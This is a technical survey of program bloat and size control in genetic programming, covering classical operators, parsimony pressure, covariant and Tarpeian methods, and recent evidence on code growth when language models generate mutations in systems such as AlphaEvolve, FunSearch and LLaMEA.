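Cartesian genetic programming sets the genome's length in advance. The genome is a numbered list of nodes, each of which specifies an operation and the inputs or earlier nodes it reads from. A program can reuse a node's result any number of times. Separate entries specify which nodes supply the outputs, and nodes with no path to an output are inactive. According to *Scaling Up Cartesian Genetic Programming through Preferential Selection of Larger Solutions* (2018), usually only a small fraction of the nodes are active.

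The fixed length of a Cartesian genome limits program size, but the active part could still grow until it filled the genome. Miller (2001), in *What Bloat?*, found that this did not happen on logic problems. *Continuous On-line Evolution of Agent Behaviours with Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2014) summarises Miller's explanation that equally good tree programs differ mostly in useless code that is part of the program, whereas a Cartesian genome can accumulate such differences in disconnected nodes without enlarging the program.

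The cause is less certain than the result. Turner and Miller (2014), in *Cartesian Genetic Programming*, tested and rejected two explanations: harmless drift among inactive nodes, and an encoding bias towards certain program lengths. Another possible cause is that mutation usually changes a fixed share of the genome, so it does more damage to programs with more active nodes.

The main benefit for someone reading the result is that disconnected nodes are easy to find and delete, though active nodes can still contain waste such as y − y. The designer also has to choose a length before knowing how much code the problem needs. Programs can end up too small, so the 2018 paper on scaling up the method proposes favouring *larger* solutions.

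### NEAT and growth by addition only

NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, evolves both the connections of a neural network and their weights. One structural mutation adds a connection, and the other adds a node in the middle of an existing connection, which it disables and replaces with two new ones. No mutation in the original method removes a node, so the operators tend to enlarge networks.

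Two other features limit the growth. The initial networks have no hidden nodes (nodes between the inputs and outputs), so every addition has to survive selection. Networks also compete mainly with others of similar structure, which gives a new node time to become useful before its network has to compete with the whole population.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested these features on a task in which a network balances two poles on a moving cart. Full NEAT always solved it, after evaluating about 3,600 networks on average. When they fixed the structure, 80% of runs failed. When they allowed growth but started from random structures, 5% of runs failed and the search needed about 23,000 evaluations. Growth therefore helped on this task, especially when it started from a minimal structure. But on a simple logic problem that needs one hidden node, NEAT's solutions averaged 2.35 hidden nodes, so some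 of the added structure was unnecessary. If a run continues after fitness has levelled off, only selection can limit such additions.

### Comparing the operators

| Operator | Expected size change | What it favours | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard subtree crossover | Zero across all cuts | Large trees, whose children are safer | Rapid growth under selection |
| Size-fair crossover | Zero at each cut | Large trees, but with less removal bias | Slower growth remains; solved fewer runs from some starting populations |
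| Homologous crossover | Zero at each cut | As size-fair, plus code in similar positions | More exact copies of parents |
| Hoist mutation | Large decrease | Programs with a good subtree | Usually discards the code near the root |
| Shrink mutation | Small decrease | Large trees, whose outer branches absorb cuts | Too weak at normal rates to offset crossover |
| Linear crossover, independent cuts | Zero without selection | A wide range of lengths | Severe bloat even when the task needs little code |
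| Linear crossover, within 10 digits | Small changes only | Lengths already common in the population | Too slow when a task needs long programs |
| Linear crossover, within 10% | Small changes relative to length | Short strings, unless length pays | Evidence only from easy test problems |
| Size-neutral UMAD | Zero | Compact effective code | Length drifts; high rates can destroy long solutions |
| Shrinking UMAD | −1.9% per child at the tested rates | Short programs | May remove code that a later solution needs |
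| Rearrangements that scale with length | Zero if additions and deletions balance | Compact genomes | High rates also remove useful code |
| Mutation in Cartesian genetic programming | Zero for the genome; the active part varies | Small active programs in practice | The designer must choose the length in advance |
| NEAT's structural mutations | Always an increase | Added structure that improves fitness | No way to remove unnecessary nodes |

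## Choosing size limits and penalties

Better variation operators can slow growth, but larger programs may still have more reliable children. The remaining option is to control size directly, by restricting which children enter the population or changing which programs become parents. A hard limit is the easiest control to add, so most practitioners start with one and try penalties if programs still bloat below it.

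### Hard limits

Koza's systems limited trees to 17 levels, and many later systems have kept that limit. Trees of that depth can still be enormous, so the limit does more to conserve memory than to keep the evolved programs readable.

The traditional way to enforce a size limit favors programs near the limit. The system applies crossover and, if the child is too large, puts a copy of the parent in the new population instead. Suppose that 40% of crossovers damage the child. A parent far below the limit then has undamaged children 60% of the time. If half the children of a parent near the limit are too large, the system replaces that half with exact copies of the parent, so 80% of this parent's children are undamaged. Inactive code provides the same advantage, and the population fills up with programs near the limit. Limits on depth tend to produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the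 maximum depth, while limits on the number of nodes tend to produce long, stringy trees close to the maximum size.

The system can avoid this by admitting the oversized child with a fitness of zero, trying again with the same parents and new crossover points, or picking new parents. Large programs lose some of their offspring when the system assigns zero fitness or picks new parents, which pushes the population away from the limit. Trying again with the same parents has a weaker effect, because large programs keep their share of children, but those children have to be smaller.

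A limit must also be large enough to allow a solution. One rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest possible solution and add 50% to 200%. The formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x can be written with as few as 11 nodes, so this rule gives a limit between 17 and 33 nodes. For most real problems nobody knows the smallest size, so finding a good limit takes trial and error.

Dynamic limits avoid part of this guesswork. The run starts with a low depth limit, and a deeper child can enter the population only if it is the best program found so far, in which case the limit rises to its depth. A "heavy" version also lowers the limit again when a new best program is shallower. In tests on formula-finding and parity problems, the heavy version generally did better than the original, but a version that counted nodes instead of levels failed on parity. Because even a small improvement can raise the limit,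 a long series of tiny gains could keep raising it on problems with continuous errors.

### A fixed price per node

The oldest form of parsimony pressure subtracts a penalty from each program's fitness f in proportion to its size ℓ:

    adjusted fitness = f − c × ℓ

The constant c, called the parsimony coefficient, is the amount of fitness a program loses for each node. The system uses the adjusted score only to pick parents. It still needs the original score to recognise a solution.

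The 6-multiplexer illustrates the effect of too large a size penalty. A program consisting only of the input D0 gets 40 of the 64 cases right. With the operations Langdon used, a nine-node program can handle one of the two address bits correctly and score 48, and a 25-node program can score a perfect 64. Each improvement adds exactly one point per extra node. If the penalty per node, c, is greater than 1, selection therefore favors the one-node program over the perfect one, and the population converges on tiny, useless programs. Evolved programs are rarely this compact at the intermediate stages, so in practice c has to be well below 1.

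A very small penalty has almost no effect under fitness-proportionate selection. At c = 0.001, a perfect tree with 1,000 useless nodes loses one point out of 64, so it has about 1.6% fewer children. Tournament selection uses only the ranking, so if two programs have the same score before the penalty, even this penalty makes the smaller one win.

Under fitness-proportionate selection, a weak penalty can also slightly increase growth. In the five-program population used earlier to illustrate Price's theorem (sizes 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, fitnesses 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6), the expected growth is 1.30 nodes without a penalty and 1.33 with c = 0.1. The penalty narrows the fitness gap between large and small programs, but it also reduces the total fitness from 20 to 16.5, so the remaining gap has a larger effect on selection.

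The right penalty per node depends on the problem, the available operations and the other settings of the run, and a constant penalty gives only partial control as the population changes. One way to set the penalty is the minimum description length principle, which counts the bits needed to write down a program and the bits needed to list its mistakes. The multiplexer system has ten symbols (four operations and six inputs), so each node takes about 3.3 bits, and identifying one wrong case out of 64 takes 6 bits. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a penalty of about 0.55 points per node. With this penalty, a perfect program beats the single input D0 only if it has 44 nodes or fewer. That is sensible if the goal is to compress the data, but it could prevent a search from succeeding if it has to pass through larger programs to reach a correct one.

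### Breaking ties by size

Lexicographic parsimony pressure does not require choosing a size penalty. It selects the fitter of two programs, and the smaller one if their fitness is equal. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* lists it as one of two size controls that often appear in mathematical analyses.

The rule would have had a strong effect late in Langdon's multiplexer runs, when most tournaments were seven-way ties between perfect trees. The smallest tree would win each tie, which should make the trees in the population shrink.

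Breaking ties in favor of smaller programs does little on problems with continuous errors, where exact ties are rare. A common remedy is to sort the scores into bands and treat all programs in a band as tied. Wider bands put more pressure on size, but they also keep selection from favoring small improvements in score.

Tie-breaking can also block useful changes. Suppose an improvement needs two new instructions, and the first has no effect until the second is added. A program with only the first instruction has the same fitness as its parent but is longer, so it loses the tie. In a large population it may survive long enough to acquire the second instruction, but a search that keeps only one program always rejects it.

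### Double tournaments and Pareto selection

A double tournament favors smaller programs even when there are no ties in fitness. In the usual version, two ordinary tournaments each pick a program by fitness, and the smaller of the two becomes the parent with a fixed probability, such as 70%. In the five-program population, tournaments of two alone raise the expected mean size from 7 to 8.52 in the next generation. Adding the size comparison reduces this to 8.02 if the smaller program wins 70% of the time. If the smaller program always wins, the expected mean is 7.28, so programs still grow slightly on average.

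Pareto selection treats fitness and size as two goals. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Of the five programs, only the one with 11 nodes is dominated, because the one with nine nodes has the same fitness. The other four are kept. This is useful when the program's reader has not decided how much accuracy to give up for brevity, because one run produces a range of options.

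The drawback of Pareto selection is that the best one-node program can never be dominated, however badly it does the task, because no program is smaller. Tiny programs can fill much of the population if nothing else limits their numbers, so systems that use Pareto selection usually need another rule that favours fitness or variety.

### Random rejection of large programs

The Tarpeian method, which Riccardo Poli introduced in 2003, gives a fitness of zero to a random selection of the programs that are larger than average. These programs can't become parents, and the system doesn't need to run them because their fitness is already set. If 40% of programs are larger than average and the method rejects 30% of those, the system skips 12% of evaluations. The skipped programs also usually take longer to run because they are larger.

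However, the method rejects programs without first measuring their fitness. In a large population with the same mix of sizes and fitnesses as the five programs, it would have to reject about 72% of the programs with 9 or 11 nodes to hold the mean at 7 nodes under fitness-proportionate selection. These are the fittest programs, and the 9-node ones are rejected at the same rate as the 11-node ones, although they do the same work with less code.

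Poli (2010), in *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming*, showed how to set the rejection rate during a run so that the mean program size either stays constant or follows a schedule the user chooses. This removes the need to tune the rate by hand. A high calculated rate means that large programs currently have a strong fitness advantage and that the method is discarding many good ones.

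### Covariant parsimony pressure

Poli and McPhee solved the problem of choosing the parsimony coefficient by recalculating it in every generation. Under symmetric crossover and fitness-proportionate selection, the expected change in mean size depends on the covariance of size and fitness. If we replace f with f − c × ℓ, that covariance becomes

    Cov(ℓ, f − cℓ) = Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ)

because the covariance of size with itself is its variance. The expected change is zero when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

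    c = Cov(ℓ, f) ÷ Var(ℓ)

This is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. The penalty therefore subtracts the fitness expected from a program's size, and selection acts on the remainder.

In the five-program population, the covariance is 5.2 and the variance is 8, so c = 0.65. Some of the adjusted scores are negative, so the calculation adds 2 to all of them. Adding a constant weakens selection but doesn't change the covariance.

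| Size | Fitness | Fitness − 0.65 × size | After adding 2 | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.95 | 1.05 | 14.5% |
| 5 | 3 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 24.1% |
| 7 | 4 | −0.55 | 1.45 | 20.0% |
| 9 | 6 | 0.15 | 2.15 | 29.7% |
| 11 | 6 | −1.15 | 0.85 | 11.7% |

The penalty lowers the expected mean from 8.3 to exactly 7. The nine-node program is still the most likely parent, but the equally fit 11-node program is now the least likely.

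The method can also steer the mean to a different size. If μ is the current mean size, f̄ the mean fitness and d the desired change, then

    c = (Cov(ℓ, f) − d × f̄) ÷ (Var(ℓ) − d × μ)

Adding a constant to the fitnesses changes f̄, so it has to be done before calculating c. In the example, adding 2 makes f̄ equal to 6. For growth of half a node, c is then (5.2 − 3) ÷ (8 − 3.5), or about 0.49, and the expected mean size is 7.5 nodes.

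Over a long run, the simple formula lets the mean size drift, because it keeps the expected size at its current value and chance fluctuations accumulate. A fixed target corrects this drift. In runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer, different versions of the method held the mean at 150 nodes, raised it by one node per generation, or made it rise and fall in a wave. Another version left growth alone until the mean reached 250 nodes and then held it there. This last version is probably the most useful in practice, because it doesn't interfere with the early growth that many problems need.

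Several conditions apply:

- The guarantee is exact only for fitness-proportionate selection. If tournaments of two use the adjusted scores in the table, the expected mean is 6.84 instead of 7. That is close, but a small error in every generation can add up, so a system that uses tournaments should steer towards a target.
- The operators must not change the mean size themselves. Otherwise the calculation also has to include the second term of Price's theorem.
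- Higher scores must be better. HeuristicLab's *CovariantParsimonyPressure.cs*, an open-source implementation, converts an error to 1 ÷ (1 + error) for this reason. It also allows a penalty on ℓ raised to a power k, with c = Cov(ℓ, f) ÷ Cov(ℓ, ℓᵏ). A power above 1 falls more heavily on unusually large programs.
- The coefficient can be negative. If smaller programs are currently fitter, the formula rewards size to stop the mean from falling. Someone who only wants to prevent growth should replace negative values with zero.

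The method controls only mean program size. A population can stay at an average of 150 nodes while most of its code is inactive, and the formula doesn't show whether 150 was a good choice. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes one way to make that choice during a run. When the programs' scores on the training data, taken across the population, no longer correlate well with their scores on separate validation data, the algorithm treats the population as overfitted and tightens the control on size. This reduced overfitting on two real datasets, but Silva's drug experiment showed that stopping growth does not always stop overfitting.

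### Operator equalisation

Operator equalisation controls the whole distribution of program sizes. The original version, by Dignum and Poli, sorts programs into bins by length and gives each bin a fixed number of places. Selection and crossover work as usual, but a child can enter the next generation only if its bin has a free place.

A later version, by Silva and Dignum, uses the results so far to give each bin places in proportion to the average fitness of its programs. In a population of 500, three bins with average fitnesses of 10, 30 and 60 get 50, 150 and 300 places. A child can still enter a full bin if it is better than every program already there, but a child longer than any existing bin allows can enter only if it is the best program of the run. A variant mutates unsuitable children until they fit into a nearby bin, instead of rejecting them.

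Experiments with these versions found almost no bloat. *Handling Bloat in GP*, a tutorial on the method, describes it as searching successfully without code growth but still needing improvement. The method's main drawback is that the system has to evaluate even the children it rejects, to find out whether they qualify for an exception.

The strongest criticism of the adaptive version comes from Silva's own logs, in which program lengths were spread almost evenly, as described earlier. The formula can easily have this effect. If the three averages are 58, 60 and 62, the bins get 161, 167 and 172 places, so the target is nearly flat even though the longest programs are the best. A flat distribution may still control growth, but it doesn't do so by finding the most promising lengths. Keeping many short programs also uses up evaluations on programs that may be too short for the task.

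### Comparing the methods

Sean Luke and Liviu Panait compared many of these ideas in *A comparison of bloat control methods for genetic programming* (2006). They combined an ordinary depth limit with each of nine methods that penalise size and tested the combinations on four problems. Using a limit and a penalty together was generally more effective than using either alone.

It makes sense to combine a size penalty with a size limit. A penalty acts on programs of every size, but an occasional huge child can survive it, especially if the child has a high score. A limit stops that child but does nothing about programs below the limit. Luke and Panait used a depth limit throughout their comparison, so their results are a better guide to choosing a penalty to add to a limit than to choosing one to replace it.

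### What mathematicians have proved

In *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Benjamin Doerr and three colleagues prove results about how the benefit of a size control changes as problems get larger, for two simplified problems, ORDER and MAJORITY. Experiments can show that a size control helped on certain problems, but they can't establish this relationship.

In both problems, a program is a binary tree whose leaves are each labelled with one of n variables or its negation. The score depends only on the labels, so scoring a tree doesn't require running it. In MAJORITY, a variable counts towards the score if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. In ORDER, it counts if its first appearance, reading from left to right, comes before any appearance of its negation. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* explains that MAJORITY imitates formulas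 in which many parts add up to an answer, while ORDER imitates conditional code, in which one part can prevent another from running.

The search keeps a single tree. At each step it copies the tree, makes one or more random edits (inserting, deleting or relabelling a tip), and keeps the copy if its score is no worse. With size control, it also rejects a copy that has the same score but is larger. If the first tree has T tips, the expected number of steps to reach a perfect score, from the worst starting tree, grows as follows:

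| Problem | With size control | Without size control |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | In proportion to T + n log n | At most in proportion to n × the largest tree size reached |
| MAJORITY | In proportion to T + n log n | At least in proportion to T + n log n, and at most in proportion to T log T + n (log n)³ |

The T term in these formulas is the time needed to clear a starting tree full of unhelpful leaves. The n log n term is the time random insertions need to find every missing variable, since the last few take much longer to find than the first.

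The proof with size control must account for useless code that arrives with an improvement. If the search makes several edits at once, one may raise the score while others add useless tips, and the search accepts the whole copy because its score is higher. Doerr and colleagues measure progress by adding ten times the number of missing variables to the number of surplus tips. They show that this total falls on average at every step, because the search deletes surplus tips faster than improvements bring them in.

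Without size control, the tree tends to grow only because the search rejects some smaller copies, and the proof for MAJORITY shows that these rejections are rare. If the starting tree is large enough compared with n, bloat is mild, and the tree grows by at most a constant factor in the time needed to solve the problem.

These results support size control less strongly than the table might suggest. For 1,000 variables, (log n)³ is about 48 times log n, but this is the gap between the proven bounds, not a measured slowdown. The lower bound without control has the same form as the result with control, so the true difference could be small for many variables. Leaving out size control has been proved to add a factor of log T only for a single variable. For ORDER without control, the bound depends on how large the tree becomes, as a theory of bloat should predict. The constants are also too loose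 for planning a run. For 100 variables, the bound with size control is about 565,000 steps plus 45 for each tip in the starting tree.

MAJORITY also suits size control. If a tree contains three more negated copies of a variable than positive ones, no single edit can raise the score. But deleting a surplus negation leaves the score unchanged and makes the tree smaller, so the search accepts the deletion and moves closer to a solution. A stricter rule that accepts only higher scores would get stuck here if it made one edit at a time. On a problem where the score rises only after two pieces of code are added, tie-breaking by size would hinder the search, because the first addition makes the tree larger without raising the score.

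The proofs also leave out populations and crossover, which real systems have and which are central to most explanations of bloat. They do show that a preference for smaller programs does not necessarily slow a search, and that size-neutral mutation does not necessarily cause runaway growth before a solution is found. Doerr and colleagues still recommend some form of size control for anyone who wants a small result, and suggest making deletions more likely than insertions as an alternative.

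### Choosing a control

No single method is best for every problem, but the following order keeps the number of settings small:

1. Run the system several times with only a generous limit that protects memory. This shows whether there is any bloat to control and provides a baseline for fitness.
2. Set a hard limit on nodes from the smallest plausible solution plus a margin. If a child is too large, try again instead of copying the parent. If no estimate is possible, use a dynamic depth limit.
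3. If programs below the limit still bloat and scores often tie, break ties by size. This is usually the right choice when the score is a number of tests passed.
4. If ties are rare, use covariant parsimony pressure with a target. Let the mean grow freely at first, then hold it at a size that people can still read. A double tournament is a simpler alternative for systems that already use tournaments.
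5. If evaluating programs takes most of the computing time, consider the Tarpeian method. If the acceptable trade-off between size and accuracy is unknown, use Pareto selection.
6. Compare the result with the baseline on held-out cases, using the same number of program evaluations for both.

### Signs of too much pressure

The clearest sign that parsimony pressure is too strong is a run that collapses to tiny programs and stays there. Averaging over many runs can hide this. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of code growth and parsimony pressure on populations in genetic programming*, found that poor average results under parsimony pressure came from "failed" populations, which obscured the runs in which the pressure had worked. Suppose that 24 of 30 runs finish with an error of 1, while the other six collapse and finish with an error of 10. The average error is 2.8, compared with 2 if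 every run without pressure finishes with an error of 2. Judged by the average, the pressure seems harmful, even though 80% of the runs improved. The remedy is to start the pressure later or reduce it, rather than abandon it.

Other signs appear earlier in a run. If the best score stops rising at a level that a single variable or constant could reach, size has probably become the main goal. A rapid increase in duplicate programs also suggests this, because there are few different tiny programs. If the programs with the best original scores regularly fail to become parents, the penalty is outweighing fitness, and the search may be losing improvements as fast as it finds them.

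## Controlling growth when a language model writes the mutations

Researchers developed the size controls in the previous section for random edits. A language model's edits are directed at a goal and can rewrite a whole program at once, so the causes of growth and the best ways to limit it may be different. Programs can still bloat, and in one experiment they reached almost six times the length of programs that scored about as well. But growth is far from universal, and it depends heavily on the starting program, the prompt and the rule for choosing survivors.

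### Growth in 121 recorded runs

In May 2026, Pelleriti and colleagues published EvoTrace, a dataset of the full records of 121 runs. They ran four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) with five language models on 16 tasks. Six of the tasks were mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and ten were C++ problems from AtCoder programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations. The dataset stores the source code of more than 10,000 programs and identifies each program's parent.

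They measured growth by comparing the best program so far with the program the run started from. In mathematics, the median run ended with 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the contest problems, both ratios stayed at about 1.0. Much of this difference probably comes from the starting programs. The contest runs began with large programs and refined them in place. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes the typical starting point as a naive solution, which leaves more room for useful growth.

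Growth of a third is far less than under standard subtree crossover, which in Langdon's tests took trees from about 14 nodes to about 750 in 50 generations. But the median line of descent from the first program to the best one had only six edits in mathematics and four in the contest problems, because most of the search went into branches that did not lead to it. Growth of 33% over six edits is about 5% per edit. At that rate, 100 successive edits would take a 100-line program to about 11,600 lines. There is no evidence in the data that growth would continue at that rate, but lines of descent this short are little evidence about longer ones. The ratios also cover only the best programs, not the population average.

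### Which of this is bloat, and which is wasted search

Some of the growth clearly paid for itself. In one mathematics run, a single edit replaced three lines with 127 that used two external libraries for numerical optimisation, and the score rose by 0.991. (Imports also complicate the measurement, since a line count leaves out the code inside the library.)

Other gains came from tuning constants in existing code. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a language model to pick out up to eight adjustable constants in each, such as step sizes. They then tried 24 settings of these constants with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to test, and left the rest of the code unchanged. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. They also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 matched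 or beat it. On one geometry problem, the run finished with a score of 0.521, while a program from earlier in the same run reached 0.886 after tuning.

In those 13 cases, any lines the search added after the intermediate program were not needed to reach the final score. Such lines were avoidable but not necessarily bloat, because the score may have risen as the search added them. The comparison covers scores but not program lengths, so it does not show how many such lines there were.

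Repeated lines are a different problem. About 30% of the lines that the models added were copies of lines that the same line of descent had deleted earlier, typically about five iterations before. In one run, a line that set a cooling rate to 0.99992 disappeared and came back several times. The share of repeats rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. (The main text counts only exact copies, but an appendix also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share of exactly repeated working code may therefore be lower.)

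Deleting a line and then restoring it is mostly wasted search. It doesn't make the program longer, but each edit uses a model call and an evaluation. Some of these repeats are useful, because restoring a line is the right response if deleting it made the program worse.

The contest programs hardly grew, but some overfitted. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 contest runs on private tests that the search had never used. In nine runs, the private score fell although the public score had risen, and the worst lost 1,995 rating points. A log of program size would not have revealed this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* also describes programs that raised their score by returning an unexpected type of value, which the evaluation function scored too highly. Such code is worthless to the user, but it is not bloat by the definition because it raises the score.

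### An experiment with and without length control

*LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of bloat, comparing runs with and without length control. It used language models to evolve selection rules, which pick parents in a genetic programming system. Each run evolved a population of 20 rules for 20 generations. To score a rule, the system ran a search with it on four datasets and averaged the accuracy (R², where 1 is perfect) of the formulas found. The line counts exclude comments and blank lines.

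| Model | Expert advice in the prompt | Score and length with control | Score and length without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 0.84, 43 lines | 0.84, 80 lines |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 0.85, 50 lines | 0.85, 124 lines |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 0.75, 41 lines | 0.75, 222 lines |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 0.81, 36 lines | 0.80, 211 lines |

The extra lines did not raise the score, so they fit the definition of bloat. Programs grew most when the prompt did not include expert advice on what a good selection rule should do, possibly because a model without that guidance adds more things to try.

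The figures are medians of only three runs, except the 222-line result, which comes from a single run because the other two did not finish within 24 hours. Turning off the control also changed the survival rule, so that each new generation replaced all of the old one except its best program. This may account for part of the difference.

The prompt asked for at most 30 lines, but the models often exceeded this limit, as the table shows. A second control therefore influenced which programs survived. A program lost points for every other program that scored at least as well and was the same length or shorter, and it lost more if their code was similar. Long near-copies of better programs tended to disappear first, while long programs that worked differently had a better chance of surviving. Keeping programs short also reduced the cost of the search, because language model providers charge by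 the token.

### Where added complexity helped and where it hurt

In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) analysed programs from several frameworks to find out whether complexity is associated with better results. The frameworks included LLaMEA, in which a language model writes complete optimisation algorithms. They converted each program into a syntax tree and measured features of the tree, such as its depth and number of nodes. They also counted the program's tokens (here the words and symbols of the programming language) and measured its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. Each "if" or loop adds at least one path. A code evolution graph plots one of these measures over a run and links each program to its parents.

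Token counts tended to rise during LLaMEA runs, especially with GPT-4o. More complex programs generally scored better at optimising unknown mathematical functions and at packing items into bins as they arrive. More complex programs scored worse on the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

The positive correlations are weak evidence that complexity helped. If programs get both longer and better as a run goes on, length and score will be correlated even if the added code does nothing. This shared trend does not explain the negative correlation so easily. On the travelling salesperson problem, a version of LLaMEA that also tunes constants found a near-optimal solution within 20 evaluations and then stopped improving. Complexity on this task still tended to rise with the number of evaluations, which is consistent with bloat.

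*LLaMEA-SAGE* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, uses these code features to steer the search. It trains a model on all the programs so far to predict a program's score from its features. It then finds the feature that affects the prediction most and adds a sentence to the prompt asking the language model to increase or decrease that feature.

The advice was almost always to increase something, most often cyclomatic complexity or the number of parameters. This is not surprising, because the predictor was trained only on scores, with nothing to favor short programs. Its advice could also reflect the general trend over a run rather than an effect of complexity. Someone who wants to limit size could use the same method but allow only requests for a decrease.

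LLaMEA-SAGE improved faster than ordinary LLaMEA early in the runs. On the first set of test functions, the two reached similar final scores. On the second, LLaMEA-SAGE had a better average score after 50 programs than LLaMEA had after 200. With five runs of each method, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.44 for both). The best algorithm LLaMEA-SAGE produced beat a competition winner on new problems with 10 and 20 variables, but not on problems with five, the size for which the winner had been tuned.

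The most useful result for controlling growth is that complexity depended on which of two basic prompts the model received. In the runs that van Stein and colleagues plotted, asking the model to refine an existing algorithm usually increased complexity, while asking for a new and different algorithm almost always reduced it, even when the prompt also asked for more complexity. Code therefore seems to build up through repeated refinement and shrink when the model starts over.

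More searching does not always lead to longer programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) evolved programs that control simulated systems. Raising the budget from 45 to 200 model calls increased the average reward from 66.6 to 143.6 and shortened the code from 80 lines to 59. This compares only two budgets, but it shows that a model can remove code as it improves a program.

### Model edits without selection

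Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to isolate the effect of a model's edits. They had a model edit a program, then edit the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid edit. The programs were written in a small language for moving an agent around a grid. In the main experiment, they tried each of 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs, giving 150 chains of edits. They also ran 150 chains with classical subtree mutation.

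The study measured the variety of programs rather than their growth. It counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which keep a program's structure but replace its specific actions, directions, tests and logical operators with placeholders. The median model chain visited only about ten skeletons, while subtree mutation visited 143 per chain. Many model chains ended up alternating among a few programs.

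This also limits program size. Programs with the same skeleton have the same number of nodes, so a chain that keeps returning to the same ten skeletons can have at most ten program sizes and cannot keep producing larger programs. Subtree mutation, however, needed a depth cap of four, which Gurkan and colleagues added to prevent unconstrained growth and keep its programs comparable in size to the model's. Under most of the prompts, the model's edits did not cause runaway growth.

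This may not hold for every prompt or model. When the instruction asked for "exploratory modifications", chains visited an average of 140 skeletons, which leaves plenty of room for programs to grow. In a smaller comparison of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton in a chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225.

This result seems to conflict with the growth under LLaMEA's refinement prompt. A likely reason is that the model in these chains saw no scores and was usually asked to change the program rather than improve it. Asking for improvement may encourage the model to add features. Selection and the richer programming language could also explain the difference. Anyone building such a system can check whether its prompt causes growth by running a chain with that prompt, accepting every valid edit and recording the number of lines.

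### Which classical explanations still apply

Price's theorem still applies, but a language model's edits, unlike symmetric subtree crossover, may change the average program size even without selection. The first step in diagnosing growth is therefore to compare each child's length with its parent's before selection acts. EvoTrace records the source code of both, so this comparison can be made from its data.

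The protection explanation probably applies less when a language model writes the mutations. It assumes that edits land at random, so that inactive code absorbs many of them. A model that is trying to improve a program can edit the active code directly. If it rewrites the whole program, inactive code may even increase the risk of damage, because every extra line is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that the model miscopies 0.1% of lines and that any mistake breaks the program. A 50-line program then survives a rewrite 95% of the time, but a 500-line program only 61% of the time. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding unused code to a program and checking whether the model's edits break the program less often.

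Removal bias depends on where random cuts fall in a tree, so it does not apply in its original form when a language model writes the mutations. A similar asymmetry may exist, because models often cannot identify whether unfamiliar code is necessary, and adding a component beside it is safer than deleting it. Pelleriti and colleagues classified such additions as composition and found them more common in mathematics, where programs grew, than in the contest problems. This is consistent with the asymmetry but does not prove it.

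Crossover bias theory explains little about program growth when a language model writes the mutations, because the theory relies on random exchanges that keep producing tiny, useless programs. Language models instead combine programs by blending them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one parent used a minimum sample size of 7, the other used 10, and the child used 8.

The argument that long programs outnumber short ones is also somewhat weaker here. A language model is more likely to produce forms that are common in its training data, so it does not sample evenly from all possible programs. The selection-free chains show how narrow this bias can be. If the model tends to write elaborate code, programs may grow for that reason alone, regardless of how many long programs exist.

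### What system builders do

How tightly a system needs to control program growth depends on whether its user will rely on the program or only on what it finds. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve in a search mode, in which the evolved program searches for a mathematical object. If someone can check the object directly, they don't have to understand the program that found it, so bloat wastes time and tokens but does not undermine the result. If people will use the program itself, its length matters much more.

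*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch limits program growth. When FunSearch picks parents, it favours shorter programs as well as higher-scoring ones. It also works best when a person writes most of the program and leaves only one critical function to evolve. The fixed part cannot grow, and the reader knows where to look for changes, but the search cannot find solutions that need a different overall structure.

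*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve's archive of programs balances fitness against diversity in features such as program length and code complexity. It mentions MAP-Elites, which divides programs into cells by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. If length is one of the features, a good short program survives even when longer ones score higher. But the method also keeps long programs, so it preserves short alternatives without pushing the search towards them. Like operator equalisation, it can spread effort over lengths that are not useful.

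A length limit in the prompt is the easiest control to add, but the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment regularly exceeded it. The limit works better when combined with a check outside the model that counts lines and either rejects long programs or makes them less likely to survive.

Builders must also decide whether the model returns a diff or the full program. A diff changes only part of the program, so unused code stays unless the model deletes it. A full rewrite lets the model drop that code by leaving it out, but it uses more tokens and may also lose something important. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the two formats with the same model on one contest problem. With diffs, 20% of the changed lines were earlier lines with new numbers, compared with 2% for full rewrites. Diffs may encourage small adjustments to constants, but full rewrites usually change more lines, which would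 lower the percentage even if the model adjusted just as many constants. The comparison did not measure which format makes programs grow faster.

Pelleriti and colleagues suggest reducing repeated edits by showing the model which lines earlier edits deleted, or by filtering out proposals that restore those lines. Their tuning results also support leaving constants to a separate optimiser, so that model calls can be used for structural changes.

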